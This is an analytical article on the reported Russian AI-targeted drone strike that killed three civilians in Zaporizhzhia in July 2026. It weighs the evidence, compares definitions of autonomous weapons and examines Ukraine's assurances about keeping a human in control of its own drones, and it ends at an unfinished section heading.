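# Reactions to the New York Times report on a Russian autonomous drone that killed civilians in Zaporizhzhia

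## The strike of 6 July 2026 and what the New York Times reported

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a small Russian attack drone flew toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. On 24 August, the New York Times reported that no pilot had been steering the drone and that software on board had picked its final target. By that account, it was an autonomous weapon, one that selects and strikes a target without further human action once activated. Diplomats, soldiers and campaigners had argued about such weapons for years, and the Times report gave them a concrete case. Ukrainian officials, European newspapers and the UN's human rights chief all reacted to the report.

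Almost everything publicly known about the drone comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Ukraine is a party to the war, so it matters which of their claims others have checked.

### At the gas station

The drone was a cheap, fixed-wing Molniya. Times correspondent Andrew Kramer likened it to a model airplane in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026).

The first official statements were short and did not mention artificial intelligence. That evening, Шподарева (2026) reported in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* that, according to the emergency service, an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man had died and nine people were hurt, including an eight-year-old boy. The head of the regional military administration added that the drone had struck the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars. The death toll later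 rose to three. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student (first reported as 18), Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Bubynets died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

In later accounts, unlike the first statements, the drone crashed before reaching its target. Kramer wrote that it hit a wall while trying to reach the station, and The Insider reported that it failed to get around a nearby building. Shrapnel from that explosion killed the three victims. The point of impact therefore does not show what the intended target was.

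The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission verified at least 437 civilian deaths and 2,610 injuries in Ukraine in July 2026, according to UN News' *Ukraine* (2026). Casualties were 70 per cent higher than in July 2025, and Danielle Bell, who heads the mission, called the total the highest for any month since March 2022. Deaths alone were the highest since May 2022, when at least 589 civilians died, according to Meduza's *437 civilians dead, 2,610 hurt* (2026). Long-range missiles and drones killed 183 people in July, short-range drones near the front killed 111, and bombs dropped from aircraft killed 105. Missiles and drones aimed mainly at Kyiv killed at least 30 people in a single night on 2 July.

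The three deaths are less than one per cent of that month's total. The UN's published figures sort weapons by type and range but don't list autonomous drones separately, so they don't show how many people those drones killed in July.

УНН's *Армія рф атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported that a Russian drone set fire to another gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 9 July, killing one person and injuring three. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia was testing autonomous drones in the city on civilian objects, such as pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, and on military recruitment centres. It is unclear why Russia would choose those targets for a test. The 9 July strike fits the pattern the officials describe, but a piloted drone could have done the same thing, and the news report did not mention AI.

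### What Kramer reported

Kramer's sources were drone experts, Ukrainian military commanders and the forensic team that examined wreckage from the fatal strike and others in the city. According to them, people programmed the drone before launch to fly to a particular gas station. It stayed on course by comparing its camera images with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, its software searched for a type of object it had been trained to recognise, "most likely propane tanks", and steered the drone towards it.

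People therefore chose the gas station. What the software chose, if the account is right, was the object within it.

That last step would separate this drone from the ones both armies already flew. Many of those have last-mile guidance, which is software that steers a drone through the final stage of an attack onto a target a human has already chosen. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software holds the drone on it. The drone Kramer describes has no pilot, and its software works from a target class, a category of object that it has been trained to recognise from many example images. Kramer's examples are "river", "military truck" and "person".

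Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. Her claim doesn't cover undocumented cases, other countries' drones or military deaths. Kramer also quoted Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". He and Bondar may well agree on the facts, but "preprogrammed tool" suggests much less independence than "guided entirely by AI".

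### The evidence, item by item

Investigators found cameras on the drones but no antennas. A pilot who flies by radio needs an antenna, so this is good evidence that nobody was flying these drones by radio. It is weaker evidence of how they found their targets. Kramer notes that some older drones also have no pilot and fly to coordinates entered before launch. Others are connected to their operator by a fibre-optic cable and need no radio link, though nobody quoted in the coverage describes finding a cable.

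The drone that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, according to the list of evidence in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). A pilot flying a drone by its camera needs it to send back video, which is detectable if sent by radio. This evidence deserves more weight than it has received because it concerns the fatal flight itself, while much of the other evidence comes from the wreckage of several drones. Like the missing antennas, though, radio silence suggests only that nobody was piloting the drone by radio, and a drone flying blindly to a point on the map would also be silent. The observation also comes from the Ukrainian side, which does not seem to have released any recording.

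Meduza also notes that the drones came at Zaporizhzhia in waves. This is evidence of the attack's scale but only weak evidence that the drones were autonomous, since Russia can also send piloted or preprogrammed drones in waves.

Investigators found that the drones contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that Nvidia sells commercially for a few hundred dollars. It can analyse camera images on board, which a drone that only follows coordinates does not need to do. Bondar called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

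The module is evidence of little more than experimentation. A computer of this sort could run last-mile guidance as well as target selection, and the same model has turned up in several types of Russian weapon. The Insider notes that Ukraine's military intelligence reported one on 12 August in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Establishing what a drone did requires knowing its program, because the hardware only limits what it could do.

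The missing antennas and the computer are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Last-mile guidance requires a person to pick the target during the flight, which can't be done without some link to the drone. If there was no link, either somebody chose the exact target before launch or the software picked it on arrival.

Ukrainian officials said the data on the module was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images Russia had loaded. The images are evidence of how the drone navigated, and they tie its route to a human decision because someone had to choose which terrain to load. They are not evidence of how the target was selected, because a drone that navigates by landmarks can still fly to a target that a person picked.

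The officials also said that code they examined on the module showed which types of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This is the only evidence that bears directly on who or what selected the target. If the description is accurate, the software was searching for a type of object and the drone would have attacked whichever example it found, which is hard to reconcile with a person having chosen the exact tank in advance.

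It is also the item outsiders are least able to check. Kramer relies on the officials' account of both the images and the code, and Ukraine does not appear to have published either. Even a complete list of target classes would only show what the software could recognise. Which of those objects it was steering for on the morning of 6 July would still have to be inferred, and because the drone hit a wall first, there is no damaged tank to confirm the inference. Kramer's "most likely" reflects this uncertainty and is worth keeping in any retelling.

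### What the newspaper checked itself

Some of the drones in these attacks failed to explode and came down mostly intact. Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters debris from two of them. The Times photographed the Nvidia module inside the drones and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin. The company added that it does not sell the product in Russia, though resellers make it widely available.

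That confirmation is solid, but it establishes only that a particular commercial computer was in drones that Ukrainian officials presented as Russian. Nvidia could not tell from a photograph what software the module had been running, and the modules in the photographs did not come from the drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii. Meduza points out that the wreckage of that drone does not appear in the Times article.

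The coverage is unclear about which drone yielded the readable data. Kramer writes of the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", which most naturally means the fatal one, and says that analysts studied debris from that attack as well as others. The Insider instead describes the modules as coming from the wreckage of other Russian drones. Code read off the fatal drone's own computer would be direct evidence of what it carried. If investigators read the code off an intact drone of the same type, their account of 6 July is an inference. It would be a reasonable one, since the drones were arriving in the same city over the same weeks with the same parts, but it would depend on Russia having loaded them all with the same software, which one might expect to vary during a test.

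The case that no pilot was flying the drone by radio therefore looks strong, and several lines of evidence support it. The only evidence that software selected the target is a description of the code by officials from one side. No one has given a reason to think that description is false, and it fits everything else the officials found.

### The warnings before the strike

The Ukrainian press reported the deaths on the day of the strike, although Kramer wrote that they had not previously been reported. The new information in August was the link between those deaths and an autonomous drone, along with the details of the Nvidia module. The drones were already public knowledge, mainly because of Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio technology specialist with the call sign "Flash". The press described him in early July as an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister and by September as an adviser to President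 Zelensky. He is almost certainly the unnamed presidential adviser whose social media posts Kramer mentions.

According to Beskrestnov, a Molniya carrying a camera and a computer but no control antenna attacked a Ukrainian military site around 30 June. His description appears in Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026), published on 1 July. Life.ru is a Russian outlet that receives money from Russia's digital ministry.

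On 3 July Beskrestnov posted a picture on Facebook of what he called the autonomous version of the Molniya with AI, and wrote that Russia had begun to use it in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, quotes his warning to residents that a drone detector no longer saves them and that they should be careful. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported the same warning in English that day. Conventional detectors work by picking up radio signals, so a drone that sends none can arrive without warning. Beskrestnov added that the military was quietly working on countermeasures, and that his own aim was to let people know first.

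Three days later the drone hit the wall by the gas station.

Beskrestnov, Ukraine's best-known drone specialist, had described a self-targeting Molniya in Zaporizhzhia before the three people died at the gas station, so Ukrainian officials did not invent the idea afterward to explain the deaths. Ukraine has said that the tests there go back to May. But Beskrestnov was advising the Ukrainian government and reasoning from the same kind of wreckage, so his posts do not independently confirm the August report. The phrase "en masse" is also his, and he gave no number.

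### Russia's response, and the months since

As of early December 2026, no Russian official appears to have responded to the Times report. Neither Meduza nor The Insider includes a comment from Moscow in its account of the story.

Russian media wrote openly about the drones. On 1 July, Life.ru presented the Molniya without an antenna as a success of the Russian defence industry and Beskrestnov's description of it as a complaint. On 4 September, after the Times report, Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) reported that Molniya drones use AI to search for and hit targets on their own. Neither article is independent confirmation from the Russian side, because both relied on Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser, whom Lenta.ru cited by way of a Telegram channel.

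Something similar happened as other outlets retold the story. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, lists the strike as one of the first "confirmed" cases of its kind. The summary is labelled as AI-generated and draws on press coverage, so it adds no confirmation to Kramer's reporting. It also wrongly states that the drone struck the gas station and that it selected the station independently, whereas Kramer reported that people had selected it. CNN Brasil's subheading dropped Bondar's qualifiers and described the strike as possibly the first time that AI-operated equipment had killed anyone. By 7 October the Ukrainian site LB.ua was presenting the autonomous targeting as settled. The introduction to its interview *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) states that analysis of the debris showed that the drone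 had chosen its own target with AI.

The most prominent official reaction came on 7 September, when Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, expressed strong concern at reports of fully autonomous drones killing people in Ukraine and called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, according to AFP's *ウクライナに「殺人ロボット」投入報告、国連人権トップが規制求める* (2026). Türk was responding to the reports, not presenting findings by UN investigators about the drone. No independent laboratory or international body seems to have publicly examined the wreckage since then, and nobody seems to have published a serious challenge to the Ukrainian account.

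## What "fully autonomous" means, and whether this drone was

Both Kramer and Türk used the words "fully autonomous". Specialists' definitions of the term vary, but they are narrower than a machine making every decision in an attack, which is how a reader could easily understand it. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which writes briefings for the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Whether the Zaporizhzhia drone qualifies depends partly on the definition and partly on details of its software that Ukraine has not published.

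### The two main definitions

One of the two most widely used definitions comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy directive. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", where "engage" means use force against. The Congressional Research Service lists "full autonomy" and "human out of the loop" as other names for this. In that usage, "full" covers choosing the target and striking it, but not everything that comes before.

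The other definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) covers weapons that select and engage targets "without human intervention" after a person has activated them. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape or movement, and the weapon strikes if the reading matches a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The person who launches the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

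The US and ICRC definitions read almost alike, but they treat groups of targets differently, which matters for this drone. The US directive has a separate category, the semi-autonomous weapon, for weapons meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, so a missile that picks a tank from a formation chosen by a person is still semi-autonomous. A general class, such as a certain model of tank, does not count as a group. The ICRC definition excludes weapons that merely lock on to "pre-defined targets" but makes no separate allowance for groups.

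A UN expert group has been negotiating over these weapons in Geneva, and its working draft may eventually matter more than either of the other two texts. The draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator. A weapon still qualifies under the draft if a person has set the parameters of the target, so Russia's choice of propane tanks as a target class would not disqualify the drone.

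All three texts rely on the word "select", and none makes its meaning clear. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, points out that the word can be read in two ways. If it covers both the operator choosing a category of target and the machine finding an actual example, no weapon selects its targets entirely by itself. If it covers only the machine's part, selection is fully automatic, but only because the definition ignores what people contributed. Sari would rather ask which tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the machine.

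The American wording may change soon. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that draws on the Washington Post.

### Who takes which decision

Sari's question is easier to answer if we split an attack into five decisions: whether to attack at all, which place to attack, which kind of object to hit there, which individual object of that kind to hit, and, until impact, whether to call the strike off. The table shows who makes each decision in four drone designs. Russia and Ukraine already fly the first three, and both have tested the fourth.

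| Decision | Piloted drone | Drone flown to preset coordinates | Drone with last-mile guidance | Drone that picks an object from a target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to attack | People | People | People | People |
| Which place | Pilot, in flight | People, before launch | Pilot, in flight | People, before launch |
| Which kind of object | Pilot, in flight | People, before launch | Pilot, in flight | People, before launch |
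| Which individual object | Pilot, in flight | People, before launch | Pilot, by marking it on the screen | Software, on arrival |
| Whether to abort | Pilot, until impact | Nobody, unless the drone has a link | Pilot, for as long as the link holds | Nobody, unless the drone has a link or its software can break off |

If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia drone's code is right, the drone belongs in the last column. As far as anyone has reported, it had no link that an operator could have used to call off the strike.

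A drone can lack a pilot without being autonomous. One that flies to preset coordinates hits the point a person chose, even if the intended target has driven away and a bus has parked there. A drone that searches for its target on arrival might avoid that mistake, and Kramer reports that such drones can be more accurate than munitions flown to coordinates. But they can also mistake something else for the target, which a drone flying to preset coordinates cannot do.

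The last two columns differ in more than one row, but the defining difference between an autonomous weapon and last-mile guidance is whether the weapon or a person chooses the individual object to attack. Who chose the place, and when, doesn't determine which kind of weapon it is. Neither does the ability to abort, because a pilot can mark a target for a drone with last-mile guidance and then lose the link, and the drone will still continue to the target the pilot picked.

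Real weapons do not always fit one column. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis on the American national security law website Just Security, describes Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. By its account, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then identify and prioritise targets with their own computer vision, and adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal. This would put them somewhere between last-mile guidance and the last column, because people chose the group and software had some part in choosing targets within it.

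The same drone model can also be piloted on one flight and autonomous on the next, so knowing the model is not always enough to tell whether a person or software chose the target. LB.ua reports that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses one such drone, the Bumblebee, from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. It can fly with or without a pilot.

### Whether the phrase fits

The first argument for calling the Zaporizhzhia drone "fully autonomous" is that the label fits how people in the field ordinarily use the phrase. Kramer uses it for AI that takes people out of the final selection of the target, which is close to the American definition. This usage doesn't imply that the drone made the decision to wage war. If "fully" required a machine to make every decision in the table, no known weapon would qualify, and the phrase would be useless.

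The one decision left to the software is also serious. In a post based on the working paper, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari gives the example of a weapon that hunts for mobile rocket launchers. Commanders may have established that such launchers are military objects, but someone or something must still identify on the spot whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. At the gas station, only the software could make that identification.

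Kushnikov's description of the drone as "a preprogrammed tool" suggests that it wasn't fully autonomous. People did program the destination and the target classes in advance, and "trained in virtual reality" presumably means that the software learned from simulated scenes. But the "specific objects" it was trained to track could be objects of a specific kind, such as propane tanks, or one individual tank. If Kushnikov meant a kind, he was describing the last column of the table in less dramatic language. If he meant an individual tank that somebody had picked out beforehand, he was disputing that the software chose anything, and his account would conflict with the Ukrainian officials' account. One sentence in a newspaper doesn't settle which he meant, though the first reading fits better with the rest of the report.

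On that first reading, a drone can be both "preprogrammed" and "autonomous", because someone has to prepare the target profile for any weapon that matches sensor data against one. But "preprogrammed" could also suggest that the drone was more predictable than it was. As Kramer explains, a machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples, and no one can fully predict what it might do. The operators may have known that the drone would look for tanks without knowing what else it would mistake for one.

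The US directive supports a better argument against the phrase. If the operators knew that the gas station had propane tanks and sent the drone to hit one of them, the tanks would seem much like a specific target group, such as a particular formation of armoured vehicles, and the drone would be semi-autonomous. The directive also counts some homing munitions that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the operators use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the targets they selected are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A drone that flies to one gas station by landmarks and only then starts looking for tanks comes fairly close to meeting that condition.

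Whether it comes close enough depends on how the Russian operators set up the flight, including how large an area the software searched, when it began searching, and whether it would have attacked a similar tank elsewhere if it had missed the station. It also depends on how many target classes were active. The officials described more than one, and software ready to attack anything on a list looks more like a weapon aimed at a general class than one aimed at a group. People who can read the code might be able to answer some of these questions.

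If the officials described its code correctly, the drone therefore counts as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, and very probably under the UN draft. It is a borderline case under the American definition. Calling it "fully autonomous" is defensible among specialists but could mislead a general audience, as the OECD's mistake about who chose the gas station shows. It is clearer to say that people chose the place and the kind of object, and software chose the specific object.

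People made the decision that put civilians in danger, which was to attack a gas station in a city. Which tank or pump the software then chose may have made little difference to someone at the station. But the same software would have far more to choose from if its operators gave it a district to search instead. Calling the drone "fully autonomous" may therefore do little to establish who was to blame on 6 July, but it may still be a reasonable warning about the design.

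### Three harder cases

Landmines show that a weapon can be autonomous without being intelligent. A person lays and arms a mine, and it later explodes in response to pressure or some other signal, without anyone choosing the victim. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and says that such weapons need not use AI. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive. It is debatable whether the American definition would otherwise cover them, since it is odd to say that a mine "selects" whoever steps on it. If it does select, it uses a very crude target profile that both a soldier and a child may match.

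This makes the ICRC's definition broader than most people expect, and some readers will think it too broad. Its advantage is that it is based on what the user can know in advance. Someone who lays a mine and someone who launches a tank-seeking drone both give up control over exactly what the weapon will strike. The sophistication of the mechanism affects how often the weapon goes wrong, but it doesn't give the user that control.

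The radar-seeking munition is harder to dismiss as a technicality. Operators can launch Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, without knowing where a radar is. It circles over an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of enemy air-defence systems, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. People described the targets and built the library, but the munition finds the individual radar. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the American definition, and it also fits the ICRC's. In the table it would belong beside the Zaporizhzhia drone, and its software even has a limited ability to abort.

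So weapons that pick an individual target from a class have existed for over thirty years, but the class here is different. A transmitting air-defence radar is a military object with a fairly distinctive signal. A propane tank can stand at a gas station, behind a restaurant or in a military depot, and its appearance is very little help in telling which.

Another Israeli weapon, Rafael's SPICE-250, is closer to the Russian drone in this respect. In its automatic recognition mode, it learns what types of target look like before a strike, then compares its camera images with what it has learned. According to the Lieber Institute post, the machine does more of the work than in the Harpy, because visible features must stand in for the features that matter legally. A camera can recognise a vehicle's shape, for instance, but not who is using it or for what.

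The third case is a drone with orders to strike anything in an area. If it flew to a random point there and exploded, it would not be selecting a target, much like an unguided shell. If it attacked the first vehicle or person its camera detected, it would be an autonomous weapon under both definitions. The American category of specific target groups would not cover it, since "anything in this area" is not a discrete group. This drone could use less sophisticated software than one that searches for propane tanks, even though its operators would leave much more of the choice of target to it.

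Many cases between a drone like that and one sent against a properly chosen group are hard to classify. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander approved, so a weapon that was semi-autonomous at launch may become autonomous because the enemy moved.

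### In the loop, on the loop and the "human element"

Officials often use the human's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target, rather than these definitions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts without human approval or supervision.

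Just Security matches the first arrangement roughly to the American semi-autonomous category and the second to what the directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous because it can select and strike a target without waiting for permission. The ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Many are also fixed in place, and most operate where there are no civilians. According to the Ukrainian account, the Zaporizhzhia drone had none of these restraints.

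A human operator's role can depend on procedure as much as on engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones with an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the person in the loop. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, without a data connection, against convoys and retreating fighters, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

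Examining the hardware of a weapon of that kind may not settle who approved the target. The Russian drone is a little easier to judge, because if it had no communications link of any sort, nobody could have approved the software's choice of target or stopped the attack after launch.

"Meaningful human control" is even looser. Diplomats and campaigners use it to mean that people should keep enough control over a weapon for the decision to use force to remain theirs, but they haven't agreed how much is enough. The US directive's version is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances. That reasoning has some merit, since a ship's defences against incoming missiles have only seconds to react and endanger few civilians, while a drone over a city can endanger many.

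But a standard this flexible is of little use for checking claims. A defender of the Zaporizhzhia strike could say that the operators kept meaningful control by limiting the drone to one gas station and a few kinds of object. A critic could answer that control isn't meaningful if nobody can see who is standing at the pumps when the drone arrives. The standard doesn't settle which of them is right. In the Lieber Institute post, Sari similarly calls meaningful human control an abstraction that frames the problem but gives little guidance on what compliance requires in practice.

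The "human element" that governments promise to keep is the vaguest of these expressions. It can mean at least four things:

1. Setting the rules. Before launch, people decide which target classes the software may attack, how closely an object must match, and when the weapon must break off.
2. Choosing the area. People decide where the weapon will search, and perhaps for how long.
3. Approving the target. A person looks at the individual object and agrees to the strike, which is what "in the loop" means.
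4. Being able to stop the strike. A person can intervene after the weapon has chosen, which is what "on the loop" means.

A weapon can have some of these forms of human control without the others. People set the rules, the area and the target for a drone flown to preset coordinates, but may be unable to stop it. With an operator-supervised weapon, a person may be able to stop a strike that nobody approved.

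Approving each individual target is the most demanding of the four in practice, because it requires a working connection and a person with time to look. It is also politically contested. According to 谭, American and Russian diplomats got a requirement for human review of AI-identified targets taken out of the UN draft in September 2026.

When an official says that a weapon keeps a human element, it helps to ask which of these four the official means. If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone that flew at the gas station had a human element in two of these senses, because people set its rules and chose the area it would search, but nobody approved its final target or could stop it.

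## Ukraine's assurance that it keeps a human in its own drones

No named Ukrainian official seems to have given this assurance in August 2026, although Ukraine's general position was already on record. In accounts of the Times report, the Ukrainian source on Ukraine's own drones is Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026 and lost the job that summer. He told the newspaper that Ukraine had also tested self-targeting drones. Meduza and Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* both reported this, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) did not mention Ukraine's drones. None of the three quotes anyone in Kyiv promising to keep a person involved.

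Two writers described such a position in the week before the Times report. On 17 August Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, wrote in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Ukraine officially does not field systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement. Two days later the reporter Lucile Brizard wrote in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that Defence Ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets. UNITED24 Media is a state-backed Ukrainian outlet, so her article is the closest thing to an official statement from August, but she does not attribute the rules to an official or a document.

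Both writers were discussing a Ukrainian test that had come to light in June. The assurance was therefore a response to questions about Ukraine's own conduct, and it came before the news that a Russian autonomous drone had killed civilians.

People who worked with drones gave this assurance in June. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), on the technology site Ars Technica, reports that representatives of defence companies at a Ukrainian embassy event told the magazine New Scientist that the government bans AI in the final stage of target interception. A Ukrainian commander told the magazine that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which humans always make the crucial decisions. He was in a position to know what his own pilots did, but his statement did not cover every unit in the army.

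### What the rule requires

These accounts differ on what the rule is. The company representatives described a ban on AI in the final stage, and Mako repeated that description in nearly the same words, while Brizard described a requirement that a human verify the target in the final stages.

Ukrainian units openly use last-mile guidance, which is AI in the final stage, so Ukraine can't be practising a literal ban on it. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres of its flight. Dozens of Ukrainian military units already use it. "Interception" usually refers to shooting down incoming drones, and Ukraine relies on automation for that too. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* reported in June that a new interceptor had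 used autonomous guidance in combat in the Kharkiv region against Shaheds, the long-range drones Russia uses to attack Ukrainian cities.

Brizard's version fits these facts better. A pilot can verify a target and then let the software fly the drone into it, so a rule requiring verification would permit last-mile guidance but forbid the kind of drone that Ukrainian officials say hit the wall in Zaporizhzhia. The company representatives may have shortened the same rule into an overstatement. All three accounts use some form of the phrase "final stage of interception", which suggests that they share one source, perhaps the embassy event. If so, they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

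UNITED24 Media also reports that Ukraine has "no official policy or framework" on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. This could be consistent with the Defence Ministry rule if the rule is only an internal instruction or a condition in contracts with manufacturers, and not part of a broader policy. The American directive is a fuller policy that is public and defines its terms, so outsiders can argue over whether a particular drone falls under it. Nobody appears to have published the text of the Ukrainian rule, or even its title and date.

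Without the rule's text, it is unclear whether it makes exceptions for tests, whether it covers interceptors that attack only other drones, and what counts as verifying a target. It is also unclear whether the rule can be enforced. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Fedorov, as minister, promoted a scheme that lets soldiers buy their own weapons from a website resembling Amazon. The more equipment units choose for themselves, the harder it may be for the ministry to know what software their drones run.

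### The 2024 "Terminator" test

The test that prompted these statements became public on 10 June 2026, in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's source, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in about the middle of 2024. He said "everything it sees will be killed" once a drone enters what he called "Terminator mode". In that mode, he said, the drones cut their communications link, searched an area with onboard AI and attacked what they found.

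These drones had less restrictive orders than the one in Zaporizhzhia, which was apparently looking for a few kinds of object at one gas station. An order to destroy everything in an area barely restricts the kind of target. If Kokhanovskyy's description is right, the quadcopters were autonomous weapons even under the American definition, under which the Russian drone is a borderline case.

The evidence that the autonomous drones killed anyone is thin. They had no link, so they sent back no video of what they attacked. Kokhanovskyy said operators later flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers" and one truck that had been hit. From this the operators concluded that the autonomous drones were responsible.

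That conclusion is plausible, but the area was a battlefield, where artillery or another unit's drones could have killed the same men. Comparing the area just before the launch with the area afterwards would help. For example, a truck that was intact in a photograph taken ten minutes before the launch and burning afterwards would be fairly strong evidence. UNITED24 Media's account contains no such comparison, and Brizard writes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are still the only evidence that soldiers have died in this way.

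He may also have a commercial reason to advertise what Ukrainian drones can do, and he was speaking two years after the event. But it would be odd for a figure in Ukraine's defence industry to invent something that the country's rules reportedly forbid. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to do so.

Kokhanovskyy supplied a claim by one informed person, but as with the Zaporizhzhia strike, some of the uncertainty disappeared in retelling. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) changed "a couple of soldiers" to two, and reported that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the deaths before adding "if true". Joe Wilkins's article for the website Futurism was headlined *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*.

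The launch matters more than the deaths, though, for judging Ukraine's assurance. If Ukrainian forces sent out ten armed drones with permission to attack anything they found, no person approved the targets, whether or not the drones hit any. Kokhanovskyy is also most likely to know about this part of the story, at first hand or from colleagues, and that part doesn't depend on what the later flights found.

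Statements about what Ukraine "deploys" can be accurate and still omit such a test. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, the analyst whom Kramer later quoted on the Zaporizhzhia drone, told GZERO Media that "killer robots" were not deployed on the battlefield, at least not yet (Nover, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Bondar had worked in Ukraine's Defence Ministry and was well informed. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the test near Bakhmut took place less than a year before the interview. She may not have known about it, or she may have thought that a single trial did not amount to deployment.

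### The tests in Crimea

Fedorov's evidence is better in one important respect, because he had been running the ministry. In the interview Kramer published on 31 July, Fedorov described a drone that chooses its targets autonomously, with no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it.

This nearly describes the Russian drone, and the man who said it had until recently overseen the rules that reportedly prohibit such weapons. He had little to gain by making Ukraine appear to be breaking them. But he was enthusiastic about the technology and named the drone he described among the projects he would consider working on if he went into private business, so he had some reason to present it as promising. He gave no dates, numbers, targets or results. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare,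 Fedorov says*, which summarised the interview the next day, did not mention the Crimea tests.

Kramer's August report relied on the same interview as his earlier article. Other outlets described the test results slightly differently. Meduza wrote that no deaths from the attacks had been reported so far, while Gizmodo wrote that there had been no civilian casualties. Gizmodo's wording is too reassuring, because casualties could have gone unreported.

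The strike in Zaporizhzhia is a good reason for caution here. Journalists and investigators could work in the city, yet seven weeks passed before anyone publicly attributed the deaths to an autonomous drone. If a Ukrainian test had killed somebody in Crimea, the Russian authorities might have announced the death without knowing or mentioning how the drone found its target. Ukraine might not know either, since operators can't see what a drone without a link has hit.

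### Which human part the assurance could mean

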